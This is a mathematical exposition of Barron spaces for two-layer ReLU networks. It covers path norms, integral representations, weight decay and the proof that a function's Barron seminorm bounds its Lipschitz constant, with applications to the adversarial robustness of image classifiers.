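# Lipschitz bounds for functions in Barron spaces and what they say about adversarial robustness

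## Adversarial perturbations, Lipschitz constants and two-layer networks

A Barron space contains every function that a two-layer neural network can compute with weights of bounded total size, however many units the network has. These functions are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that when the input moves by some distance, the output moves by at most that distance times a constant that depends on the weights. This property is relevant to adversarial robustness, a classifier's ability to keep its answer when someone makes a small, deliberately harmful change to the input.

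### Small changes that alter a label

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-labelling network, classified correctly. They shifted each colour value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (see the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Goodfellow and colleagues chose the direction of each shift using the gradient of the training loss, which gives the rate at which the network's error grows as each colour value grows. They used only the sign of each rate and moved every value in the direction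 that increased the error.

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each and intensities between 0 and 1. Adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of the classifiers they targeted to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. A network's accuracy under random noise is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under adversarial perturbations, and a robustness guarantee has to cover the worst direction.

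Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how its size is measured, and two measures are most common. The ℓ2 size is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the panda perturbation has ℓ∞ size 0.007. If every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ size is 0.1 and the ℓ2 size is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If only one pixel changes by 0.1, both sizes are 0.1. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the perturbation of smallest ℓ2 size that would produce a label of their choosing, and printed a set of photographs that were all classified as "ostrich". Much of the later work on images uses ℓ∞ because, as Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) repeat in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, an adversary can change every pixel at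 once by an amount too small for the eye to see. Neither measure models human vision, since shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel can be a large perturbation in both.

In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) define adversarial examples relative to an unspecified norm. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example to x if it lies within a set distance of x in that norm, x and x′ truly belong to the same class, and the classifier labels x correctly but x′ incorrectly.

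### The Lipschitz constant and the dual norm

Let f be a function that turns an input into a single number, for instance a score that is positive for "panda" and negative for anything else. Its Lipschitz constant in a given norm is the smallest L such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

If the Lipschitz constant L is 3, a perturbation of size 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.3. An image classified as a panda with a score of 0.5 therefore keeps that classification. The same reasoning gives a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the predicted class provably cannot change.

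The constant is global when x and y range over all inputs, and local when they range over a smaller set, usually a ball around one input. The function x² has a local constant of 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and 20 on the interval from −10 to 10, but no global constant. Functions computed by ReLU networks always have a global constant, but Petersen and Zech caution that it may be pessimistic, since the function can be much flatter near a particular input than at its steepest point.

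A perturbation δ changes the output of a linear function w·x by w·δ, so the function's Lipschitz constant is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most 1. This is called the dual norm of w. For example, if w = (3, −4) and δ has size at most 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate can move by 0.1 independently. The output rises most when the changes match the signs of w, so the worst choice is δ = (0.1, −0.1), which raises the output by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. This is 0.1 times 7, the ℓ1 norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the ℓ2 norm is used instead, the total length of δ is at most 0.1, and the worst choice points along w. It is δ = (0.06, −0.08), which raises the output by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, or 0.1 times 5, the Euclidean length of w. In general, the ℓ1 norm is dual to the ℓ∞ norm, and the ℓ2 norm is dual to itself.

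The difference between 7 and 5 in two dimensions is modest, but with many inputs the corresponding difference is large. If w has n entries of average magnitude m, its ℓ1 norm is mn, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can move the output by εmn. This effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, although no input changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under perturbations of ℓ∞ size 0.25. A shift of a quarter of the intensity range is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

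Networks with random weights show the same dependence on the norm, so a Lipschitz constant means very little unless its norm is stated. Dirksen and colleagues prove that, for a standard random initialization of a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is of order √d and the ℓ∞ constant is of order d. For an MNIST digit, √d is 28 and d is 784.

### From slopes to the constant

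ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions: the input space splits into finitely many regions, the function is linear plus a constant on each, and the pieces join without jumps. The gradient is constant within each region. On a convex domain, meaning one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant of such a function equals the largest dual norm among these gradients. (The domain should also have an interior, and only regions that fill some of it count.)

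Let G be that largest dual norm. The segment from x to y, for any two points x and y of the domain, passes through finitely many regions. On a stretch that makes up a fraction t of the segment, inside a region with gradient g, the output changes by t g·(y − x). By the definition of the dual norm, this is at most t times the dual norm of g times ‖y − x‖, and so at most tG‖y − x‖. The fractions add up to 1, so the total change is at most G‖y − x‖. No smaller constant works. From a point inside the region where the gradient has dual norm G, a step in the worst direction for that gradient changes the output by exactly G times the size of the step, as long as the step is short enough to stay in the region. The same argument applies at any point where f has a gradient, so the dual norm of the gradient there is an easily computed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

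The equality can fail on a set that is not convex. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) states it for any open set, but the proof there also runs along the segment from x to y, which may leave a non-convex set. For example, a function of one variable could be 0 up to x = 0, rise to 1 at x = 0.1 and stay there. On the union of the intervals (−1, 0) and (0.1, 1), its gradient is zero everywhere, but its Lipschitz constant is 10 because the function rises in the gap between them. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) includes the convexity condition in its version of the theorem. Balls around an input are convex in either norm, so the condition holds in the usual applications.

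The boundaries between regions, where the function has a kink and no gradient, need no separate treatment. *LipBaB* (2021) explains that the generalized gradients at a kink are weighted averages of the gradients next to it, so their norms never exceed the largest norm among those gradients. Software can still compute the wrong slope at these boundaries. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it sets the slope of max(0, x) at zero to 0.

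### One neuron, and a sum of them

A ReLU neuron is the function a·max(0, w·x + b). The vector w holds its input weights, b is its bias and a its output weight. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the name of the operation max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. A two-layer ReLU network with m neurons is a sum

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ max(0, wₘ·x + bₘ).

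The first layer computes the m neurons and the second adds them up. Many authors call this a shallow network or a network with one hidden layer. Some definitions also add a constant to the output, but a neuron with w = 0 already supplies one, and adding a constant doesn't change the Lipschitz constant.

With two inputs, the graph of a neuron is like a sheet of paper creased along the line w·x + b = 0. Where w·x + b is negative, the paper lies flat at height 0. On the other side it tilts, upward if a is positive and downward if a is negative, and its steepest slope, at right angles to the crease, is |a| times the Euclidean length of w. For a = 2, w = (3, −4) and b = 5, the crease is at distance 1 from the origin and the slope is 10. With more than two inputs, the crease is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The gradient is 0 on one side of it and aw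 on the other, so the neuron's Lipschitz constant is |a| times the dual norm of w. In the example, this is 10 when input distances are measured in ℓ2 and 14 when they are measured in ℓ∞.

Each neuron added to a two-layer network adds a crease that runs straight across the whole input space, unlike the creases in deeper networks, which bend. Within a region between creases, the gradient is the sum of aw over the neurons whose ReLU is positive there. Suppose we add a second neuron, with a = −1, w = (6, 0) and b = 0, to the one above. The two creases cut the plane into four regions, with gradients (0, 0), (6, −8), (−6, 0) and, where both neurons are positive, (0, −8). Their ℓ1 norms are 0, 14, 6 and 8. The network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is the largest of these, 14, which is the same as before we added the second neuron.

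A neuron's weights are not unique. For any positive number λ, max(0, λz) = λ max(0, z), a property called positive homogeneity. Multiplying w and b by λ and dividing a by λ therefore does not change the function the neuron computes. λ must be positive because a negative λ would swap the flat and tilted sides of the crease. For example, the neuron with a = 2, w = (3, −4), b = 5 computes the same function as the one with a = 0.2, w = (30, −40), b = 50. The crease is in the same place and the slope is still 10, but the sum of the squared weights rises from 54 to about 5,000. That sum therefore depends on which weights are chosen to represent the function. The rescaling does not change the product |a|‖w‖ or the quantity |a|(‖w‖ + |b|), from which the Barron norm is built.

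### Bounding sensitivity through the weights

Petersen and Zech trace the idea of limiting the Lipschitz constant as a defence to the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which reported that small perturbations caused images to be misclassified as ostriches. Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer of a network. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so a layer can stretch a perturbation by no more than its weight matrix can. The product of the layers' bounds then limits the whole network. For AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, the bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11 per layer, and their product is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist. They suggested penalizing the layers' bounds during training, mainly in the hope of improving accuracy on new data.

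The same method works for other norms. For ℓ∞, a layer's factor is the largest ℓ1 norm (again the dual norm) among the rows of its weight matrix (*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, 2018). However, strict limits on each layer also restrict which functions a network can represent. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove that a ReLU network whose weight matrices never increase a vector's ℓ2 norm cannot represent the absolute value function, even though that function has Lipschitz constant 1.

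Computing the constant exactly would avoid the looseness, but this is NP-hard in general for the ℓ2 norm. A two-layer network with 100 neurons and 784 inputs can have 2¹⁰⁰ regions, each with its own gradient. Jordan and Dimakis built an exact method for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, but it takes exponential time in the worst case, and they did not expect it to scale to large image classifiers.

A bound that uses only the size of the weights can be computed in a single pass over them, but we still need to know whether it can limit how far a small input change moves the output, and how tightly. The two-neuron network above shows that such a bound cannot be exact, since its second neuron added weight without adding sensitivity. A useful measure would have to stay the same when individual neurons are rescaled, match the norm used to measure the adversary's perturbations, and stay finite as the number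 of neurons grows.

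## Functions written as integrals of ReLU neurons

The product |a|(‖w‖ + |b|), which we can call the size of a neuron, has two of these properties. Rescaling the neuron does not change it, and we can measure w in the dual of whichever norm limits the adversary's perturbations. A network's path norm is the sum of the sizes of its neurons. Writing the network as an average helps show how this sum can stay finite as the number of neurons grows.

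### From a finite average to an integral

E and Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Representation Formulas and Pointwise Properties for Barron Functions*, write a two-layer network with m neurons as

f(x) = (1/m) (a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)),

where σ(z) is short for max(0, z). (The first author's surname is the single letter E.) Any sum of neurons takes this form once we multiply each output weight by m. The path norm is then the average cost of a neuron, and its value stays the same.

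This average is also the expected output of one neuron picked at random from the m. We can just as well pick the neuron from any other probability distribution π over the parameters (a, w, b), including one that spreads over infinitely many neurons. The function becomes

f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x + b) dπ(a, w, b).

For example, x² = 2∫₀¹ σ(x − t) dt for every x between 0 and 1, because the integrand is x − t up to t = x and zero after that. Every neuron here has a = 2, w = 1 and bias −t, with t spread evenly over [0, 1], so the average of |a|(|w| + |b|) is 2 × (1 + ½) = 3. No finite ReLU network computes x² exactly, since finite networks are piecewise linear. A network with evenly spaced kinks approximates x² more closely as neurons are added, but its path norm is about 3 whether it has 100 neurons or 10,000.

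### Why the norm is an infimum

Many distributions can represent the same function. If (a, w, b) and (−a, w, b) are equally likely, the neurons cancel and f is zero everywhere. E and Wojtowytsch point out that the usual random initializations have this symmetry, so an infinitely wide network starts training as the zero function even though the average of |a|(‖w‖ + |b|) over its neurons is positive.

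Neurons can also cancel in less obvious ways. Since z = σ(z) − σ(−z), a pair of neurons can compute any linear function. Writing (x + 1) − x − 1 = 0 with three such pairs gives

σ(x + 1) − σ(−x − 1) − σ(x) + σ(−x) − σ(1) + σ(−1) = 0.

These six neurons have a path norm of 8, but they sum to the zero function. With two inputs, we can also vary the directions of the neurons. We can build x₁² + x₂² on the unit disc from neurons that point along the two coordinate axes, along any rotated pair of axes, or evenly in all directions.

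The average cost therefore belongs to a particular set of weights. To get a quantity that belongs to the function, we take the smallest average cost over all distributions that represent it:

‖f‖ = inf ∫ |a|(‖w‖ + |b|) dπ(a, w, b).

This is the Barron norm, and the Barron space is the set of functions for which it is finite. The infimum (inf) is the greatest lower bound, which exists even if no distribution attains it. The path norm of any network that computes f is an upper bound on ‖f‖, but it can be far larger than ‖f‖, as in the six-neuron example.

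*A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2018) introduced the name in honour of Andrew Barron's work on approximation by neural networks. The definition above is from their 2021 paper, *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*. They take inputs from the cube [0, 1]ᵈ and measure w in the ℓ1 norm, which is the right choice for ℓ∞ perturbations. The representation only has to hold on the cube, and a smaller domain can lower a function's Barron norm.

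### Equal costs and signed measures

E and colleagues define a family of norms, one for each p from 1 to ∞. For finite p, they average the p-th power of the size of each neuron's parameters and take the p-th root. For p = ∞, they take the largest size among the neurons. They prove that all these norms are equal for ReLU neurons, even though a larger p penalizes uneven sizes more heavily, which might suggest a larger norm and a smaller space.

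The proof makes neurons with large path norms more likely and shrinks their output weights to compensate. Suppose two neurons are equally likely and have path norms 1 and 3, so the average is 2. We change their probabilities to ¼ and ¾ and rescale their output weights so that both have path norm 2. The first neuron's contribution was ½ × 1 and is now ¼ × 2, and the second's was ½ × 3 and is now ¾ × 2. The function is therefore unchanged, but the largest path norm now equals the average. For any distribution with average path norm Q, we multiply each neuron's probability by its path norm divided by Q and rescale its output weight to compensate, which gives every neuron path norm Q.

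This relies on positive homogeneity, since a neuron's parameter norm must scale in proportion to its output. For other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, E and colleagues add 1 to ‖w‖ + |b|, and the spaces for different p are no longer equal. Lu and Zhang (2026) warn in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks* that without homogeneity, the plain parameter norm may not define a normed space.

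Homogeneity also gives a second way to write the integral. We first rescale every neuron so that ‖w‖ + |b| = 1, which places (w, b) on a unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions. (In the ℓ1 norm, this "sphere" has flat faces.) Neurons at the same point of the sphere now differ only in their output weights, and we can replace these by their average, which never raises the cost. Finally, we multiply the probability at each point by the output weight there. The result is a signed measure μ, a distribution of positive and negative mass over the sphere:

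f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(w, b).

The total variation of μ is its positive mass plus the absolute value of its negative mass. The Barron norm of f is the smallest total variation among all signed measures that represent f. To turn a signed measure with total variation V back into a probability distribution over neurons, we divide the absolute value of its mass by V and give each neuron an output weight of V or −V, matching the sign of the mass.

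Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, worked with signed measures of this kind before the name "Barron space" existed. Because the sphere is closed and bounded, some measure representing the function always attains the smallest total variation. The function is also linear in μ, although it is nonlinear in a, w and b together. E and Wojtowytsch use this to show that the Barron space is complete, meaning that every sequence of functions whose mutual distances in the Barron norm shrink to zero has a limit in the space.

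### The seminorm and weight decay

If we shift a function sideways, its Barron norm can change a great deal. The hat function max(0, 1 − |x|) rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It is the sum of three neurons,

σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1),

with path norm 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If we move the hat so that its peak is at x = 100, the same three neurons need biases of −99, −100 and −101, and their path norm rises to 404. The hat is no steeper than before.

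*Optimal Bump Functions for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2022) therefore also uses a version of the norm without the bias. This Barron seminorm [f] is the smallest average of |a|‖w‖ over all representations of f. It never exceeds the Barron norm, is zero for constant functions, and does not change when we shift f. The three neurons of the hat contribute 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 wherever the hat is located. The seminorm is also more natural for bounding sensitivity, because |a|‖w‖ is the Lipschitz constant of a single neuron.

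Ordinary weight decay, the training penalty on the sum of squared weights, computes this seminorm. The reason is the inequality between the arithmetic and the geometric mean. For any neuron,

|a|‖w‖ ≤ ½(a² + ‖w‖²),

because the right side minus the left is ½(|a| − ‖w‖)², which is never negative. The two sides are equal when |a| = ‖w‖, and we can always reach this point by rescaling. Take the neuron from the previous section with a = 2 and w = (3, −4). The product |a|‖w‖ is 10, and half the sum of squares is ½(4 + 25) = 14.5. If we multiply w and b by √(2/5) and divide a by the same number, both |a| and ‖w‖ become √10, and half the sum of squares falls to 10. So if we minimize half the sum of squares over all weights that represent f, we get the same number as if we minimize the sum of |a|‖w‖.

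*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) shows that minimizing the sum of the squared weights is equivalent to fixing every w at length 1 and minimizing the sum of the absolute output weights. It also shows that, with N training points, some minimizer of the training loss plus weight decay uses at most N + 1 neurons, so a network with N + 1 neurons can reach the same minimum as an infinitely wide one.

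The equivalence requires the penalty to leave out the biases, and Savarese and colleagues note that penalizing them would change their results substantially. It also requires the best possible weights; if training stops at other weights, half the sum of squares is only an upper bound on the seminorm. Weight decay squares each entry of w separately, so it controls the seminorm with ‖w‖ in ℓ2. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the relevant norm of w is ℓ1, which can be up to √d times as large.

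### One input

E and Wojtowytsch prove that a function f on [0, 1] lies in the Barron space exactly when its derivative f′ has bounded variation, meaning that the total size of its rises and falls is finite. If f is piecewise linear, this total variation is the sum of the absolute slope changes at the kinks. If f has a continuous second derivative, it is ∫|f″(t)| dt.

One direction of the proof follows from a formula that rebuilds f from its second derivative:

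f(x) = f(0) + f′(0)x + ∫₀¹ f″(t) σ(x − t) dt.

We start at height f(0) with slope f′(0). At each point t the slope changes by f″(t) dt, and a neuron with its kink at t makes precisely that change. The first two terms are neurons as well, since f(0) is f(0)·σ(1) and x equals σ(x) on [0, 1]. A neuron with its kink at t costs 1 + t per unit of output weight, which is at most 2. The Barron norm is therefore at most twice

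|f(0)| + |f′(0)| + total variation of f′.

For the other direction, we take a single neuron with |w| + |b| = 1 and output weight ±1. Its value at 0 is at most |b| in absolute value, its slope there is at most |w|, and its slope changes by at most |w| in total, so the expression above is at most |b| + 2|w| ≤ 2. Averaging over neurons bounds the expression by twice the Barron norm. The two quantities are therefore equivalent norms, each at most twice the other. For x², the expression equals 2, since the slope rises from 0 to 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and infinitely many teeth in [0, 1] is Lipschitz but lies outside the space, because its slope changes add up to infinity.

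For functions on the whole real line, Savarese and colleagues showed that the seminorm equals the larger of the total variation of f′ and |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|. Here f′(−∞) and f′(∞) are the slopes of f at the far left and far right.

| Function on the real line | Total variation of f′ | Sum of the end slopes, in size | Seminorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| absolute value of x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
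| hat function | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The function x in the last row has no kinks, but it still takes two ReLU neurons, σ(x) and −σ(−x), because each is flat on one side. Together they give a slope of 1 everywhere. On [0, 1], σ(x) alone is enough, and the seminorm of x is 1.

The formula also shows which functions weight decay favours when the network's function must pass through given data points. Joining neighbouring points by straight lines, with suitable slopes beyond the first and last points, gives the smallest possible seminorm. Other functions usually achieve the same minimum, because a slope that increases gradually from 1 to 3 has the same total variation as one that jumps from 1 to 3.

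### Many inputs and the Fourier class

With d inputs, the slope changes along creases that can run in any direction, and a single second derivative no longer describes them. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) uses the Radon transform, which records the integral of a function over every hyperplane. Each neuron has its crease on one hyperplane, so the transform can sort the creases by direction and position. Apart from a correction for the linear part of f, the seminorm is roughly the total size of the (d + 1)-th derivative of the Radon transform, taken as the hyperplane shifts without changing direction.

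A function therefore has a finite seminorm if all its derivatives up to order d + 1 exist and are integrable. E and Wojtowytsch give a similar condition with square-integrable derivatives, where the order must exceed d/2 + 2. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the first condition requires integrable derivatives up to order 785, and the second requires square-integrable derivatives up to an order above 394. Neither condition is necessary, because a single ReLU neuron has a finite seminorm but is not differentiable at its kink.

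Rezaei and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning*, state that on any given ball, every infinitely differentiable function agrees with some function in the Barron space, though the norm of that Barron function may be very large. Ongie and colleagues calculated that the seminorm of a round bump of fixed height grows like 1/ε as its radius ε shrinks. High dimension alone does not make the seminorm enormous. For odd d of at least 3, a bound from Ongie and colleagues, restated by Wojtowytsch, gives a seminorm of at most 2d(d + 5) for the bump that equals (1 − ‖x‖²)ᵏ inside the unit ball and 0 outside, with k = (d + 1)/2 + 2.

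Barron's own condition, from 1993, used the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a sum of waves. A wave cos(ω·x) varies only in the direction of ω, so we can treat it as a function of one input. Its second derivative in that direction has size up to ‖ω‖², and the formula for one input turns the wave into neurons with a total cost of about ‖ω‖². If f̂(ω) is the amplitude of each wave in f, the total cost is finite whenever

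∫ ‖ω‖² |f̂(ω)| dω

is finite. E and colleagues restate the resulting bound for the cube [0, 1]ᵈ. The Barron norm is at most twice this integral (with ‖ω‖ in ℓ1) plus 2‖∇f(0)‖₁ + 2|f(0)|, where ∇f is the gradient. Barron studied sigmoid neurons and weighted each amplitude by ‖ω‖ instead of its square. For ReLU, E and Wojtowytsch note that no power lower than 2 is enough.

The functions that meet the ReLU version of this condition form a strictly smaller class than the Barron space. They all have continuous derivatives, so the class excludes every finite ReLU network that has a kink. For example, three neurons compute the hat function exactly, but its Fourier transform shrinks only as fast as 1/ω². Multiplying by ω² cancels that decay, so the integral is infinite.

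### Names for closely related spaces

Researchers taking different approaches to these functions gave them different names. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks*, compared several of them using variation spaces. We choose a set of basic functions, called a dictionary, and take all weighted sums of them in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, together with the limits of such sums. The variation norm of f is the smallest number by which we must divide f to bring it into this set.

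| Name | What the norm or seminorm counts | Compared with the Barron space on a bounded domain |
|---|---|---|
| F1, from Bach | Total variation of a signed measure over normalized neurons | Same functions, and the same norm if both normalize the weights alike |
| Variation space of ReLU neurons | Output weights, with every w of Euclidean length 1 and biases in a fixed range | Same functions, equivalent norm |
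| Radon-BV space | Output weights, with biases and linear functions free of charge | Same functions, but the seminorm is zero for all linear functions plus constants |
| Spectral Barron class, after Barron's 1993 paper | Wave amplitudes times a power of the frequency | Fewer functions, if the power is 2 |

In the second row, the equivalence involves a factor of order √d when the Barron norm measures w in ℓ1. Siegel and Xu attribute this factor to the difference between ℓ1 and ℓ2, the same difference that distinguishes weight decay from protection against ℓ∞ perturbations. *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023) also states that the Radon-BV space and the ReLU variation space coincide on a domain. Rezaei and Wojtowytsch call Barron spaces "representational" when they need to distinguish them from the spectral class. The value of "the Barron norm" in a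 bound can therefore differ considerably depending on how the source treats the bias, the norm on w and the domain.

### How many neurons an approximation needs

A function f in the Barron space may need infinitely many neurons, but a finite network can approximate it. We can build this network from the integral by picking m neurons at random from a distribution that represents f and averaging them. E and colleagues describe this as Monte Carlo integration, which estimates an average from a random sample.

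We can choose the distribution so that every neuron has path norm ‖f‖. For an input x in the cube, |w·x + b| is at most ‖w‖₁ + |b|, so each neuron's output is at most ‖f‖ in absolute value. The variance of one randomly picked output is then at most ‖f‖², and averaging m independent picks divides the variance by m. The expected squared error is therefore at most ‖f‖²/m at each input, and so on average over inputs. At least one choice of m neurons has an average squared error no larger than the expected value, so there is a network whose root-mean-square error is at most ‖f‖/√m. Its path norm is at most ‖f‖ because it averages neurons with path norm ‖f‖. E and colleagues, who allow the neurons' path norms to vary, prove a squared error of at most 3‖f‖²/m with a network path norm of at most 2‖f‖.

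A function with Barron norm 10 can be approximated with an error of 0.1 using at most 10,000 neurons, and halving the error quadruples this bound. The bound does not depend directly on the number of inputs, although the norm can. For general continuous functions of d inputs, E and Wojtowytsch give the number of neurons needed for an error of ε as on the order of ε⁻ᵈ, which is 10⁷⁸⁴ for ε = 0.1 and 784 inputs. For inputs from a bounded set, they also cite a faster rate for m neurons, √(log m) · m^(−1/2 − 1/d), which holds even for the largest error over all inputs in the set. With 784 inputs, the exponent of m changes only from −0.5 to about −0.501.

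E and colleagues also prove a converse. If a sequence of two-layer networks with path norms of at most Q converges at every point of the cube to a continuous function, that function has a Barron norm of at most Q, even if the number of neurons grows without limit. Without the bound on the path norm, these networks could approximate every continuous function on the cube, including arbitrarily steep ones.

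## Why a bounded norm bounds the response to an input change

A bound on the norm rules out such steepness. For every function f in the Barron space and all inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖x − y‖,

so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most its Barron norm. E and Wojtowytsch prove this for any norm on the inputs, provided that the Barron norm measures w in the dual norm. The proof bounds the response of each neuron separately and adds up the bounds, which is also why the result usually exceeds the true constant.

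### The proof, line by line

Take any distribution π of neurons that represents f. The change in the output is

f(x) − f(y) = ∫ a [σ(w·x + b) − σ(w·y + b)] dπ(a, w, b),

and we can bound its size in three steps:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ∫ |a| |σ(w·x + b) − σ(w·y + b)| dπ

≤ ∫ |a| |w·(x − y)| dπ

≤ ‖x − y‖ ∫ |a|‖w‖ dπ.

The first line holds because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values (the triangle inequality). If one neuron's output rises by 3 and another's falls by 2, the sizes of the changes add up to 5, although the net change is only 1.

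The second line uses the fact that σ never increases the distance between two numbers s and t. The difference σ(s) − σ(t) is s − t if both are positive, 0 if both are negative, and s, which is less than s − t, if s is positive and t is negative. The bias b appears in both w·x + b and w·y + b, so it cancels when we subtract them.

The third line, |w·(x − y)| ≤ ‖w‖‖x − y‖, follows from the definition of the dual norm. Only this step uses a norm on the inputs, so the same weights give a bound for perturbations measured in any norm, as long as we measure w in its dual.

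The left side of the chain does not depend on π, so the inequality holds for every distribution that represents f. We can therefore replace the last integral by its infimum over all of them, which is the Barron seminorm:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ [f] ‖x − y‖.

Since [f] is at most ‖f‖, this gives the theorem.

### Biases and domains

Wojtowytsch states the result with the seminorm, which leaves out the biases. For the hat with its peak at x = 100, this gives a bound of 4, while including the biases gives 404. For another of Wojtowytsch's examples, log(1 + x²) on the whole real line, the full norm gives no bound. E and Wojtowytsch show that a function with finite Barron norm on the whole space must be the sum of a bounded function and one that scales in proportion to its input. Because log(1 + x²) grows without limit but more slowly than any straight line, it is not such a sum, and its Barron norm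 is infinite. Its slope, 2x/(1 + x²), falls from 0 to −1, rises to 1 and returns to 0. The seminorm equals the total variation of the slope, which is 4, and the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

The bias term in the full norm bounds the value of f at the origin, f(0) = ∫ aσ(b) dπ, so that |f(0)| ≤ ‖f‖. This value affects how large f can get, but a perturbation of the input cannot change it.

The proof compares x and y directly, without using the points between them, so it holds on any set of inputs where the representation is valid, even if the set is not convex. By contrast, the largest gradient is guaranteed to equal the Lipschitz constant only on convex domains.

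### Other activation functions

If we replace ReLU with an activation function whose slope is at most L in absolute value, only the second line of the proof changes, and the bound is multiplied by L. Na and Yang (2026) write out the argument for this case in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*. L is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and ¼ for the sigmoid.

The leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small factor ε, also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Wojtowytsch points out that it can be written with two ordinary ReLUs as σ(z) − εσ(−z), so both activations produce the same functions and have equivalent seminorms. The bounds can still differ. With ε = 0.1, a single leaky neuron with a = w = 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its weights give a bound of exactly 1. If we rewrite it with ReLU neurons, the weights give a bound of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

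The argument fails for an activation such as z², because its slope is unbounded. The gradient of the neuron a(w·x + b)² is 2a(w·x + b)w, which grows with the bias and with the distance from the origin. A bound would also need limits on the biases and the inputs.

Na and Yang measure the input change in ℓ2 but w in ℓ1. Their bound is correct because the ℓ2 norm of w never exceeds its ℓ1 norm, but it is much looser than necessary. With w in ℓ1, the third line of the proof also works for input changes measured in ℓ∞. If every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 bound is 28 times as large as the ℓ∞ bound.

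### The gradient counts only active neurons

For very small perturbations we can replace the inequalities by an exact formula. Call a neuron active at x if w·x + b is positive. As in a finite network, only the active neurons contribute to the gradient:

∇f(x) = ∫ a w dπ(a, w, b), taken over the neurons with w·x + b > 0.

This holds wherever the neurons with a crease through x carry no weight. E and Wojtowytsch also treat points on the creases. If we move from x in a direction v, a neuron with its crease at x contributes aσ(w·v) to the slope, which is nonzero only if the move leads onto the neuron's tilted side. The slope in direction v therefore jumps at x by the total of a|w·v| over the neurons whose creases pass through x. If the creases are spread out so evenly that this total is zero for every x and v, f has a continuous gradient even though no single neuron does.

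For example, the function x² on [0, 1] can be built from neurons with a = 2, w = 1 and evenly spread creases. At the point x, the active neurons are those with creases to the left of x. They make up a fraction x of the total, so the slope is 2x, which is the derivative of x².

The gradient at x is the sum of the vectors aw over the neurons active at x, whereas the seminorm is the sum of their lengths |a|‖w‖ over all neurons. The bound is therefore loose when some neurons are inactive at x, or when the vectors of active neurons point in different directions and partly cancel.

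The Lipschitz constant can be smaller than the seminorm, as it is for |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x). The two neurons are never active together, so the slope is 1 or −1 and the Lipschitz constant is 1, but the weights |a||w| add up to 2. No other choice of neurons gives a smaller sum, because the slope of |x| jumps by 2 at zero and only neurons with a crease at zero can contribute to that jump, each by at most |a||w|. The seminorm is therefore exactly 2, twice the Lipschitz constant.

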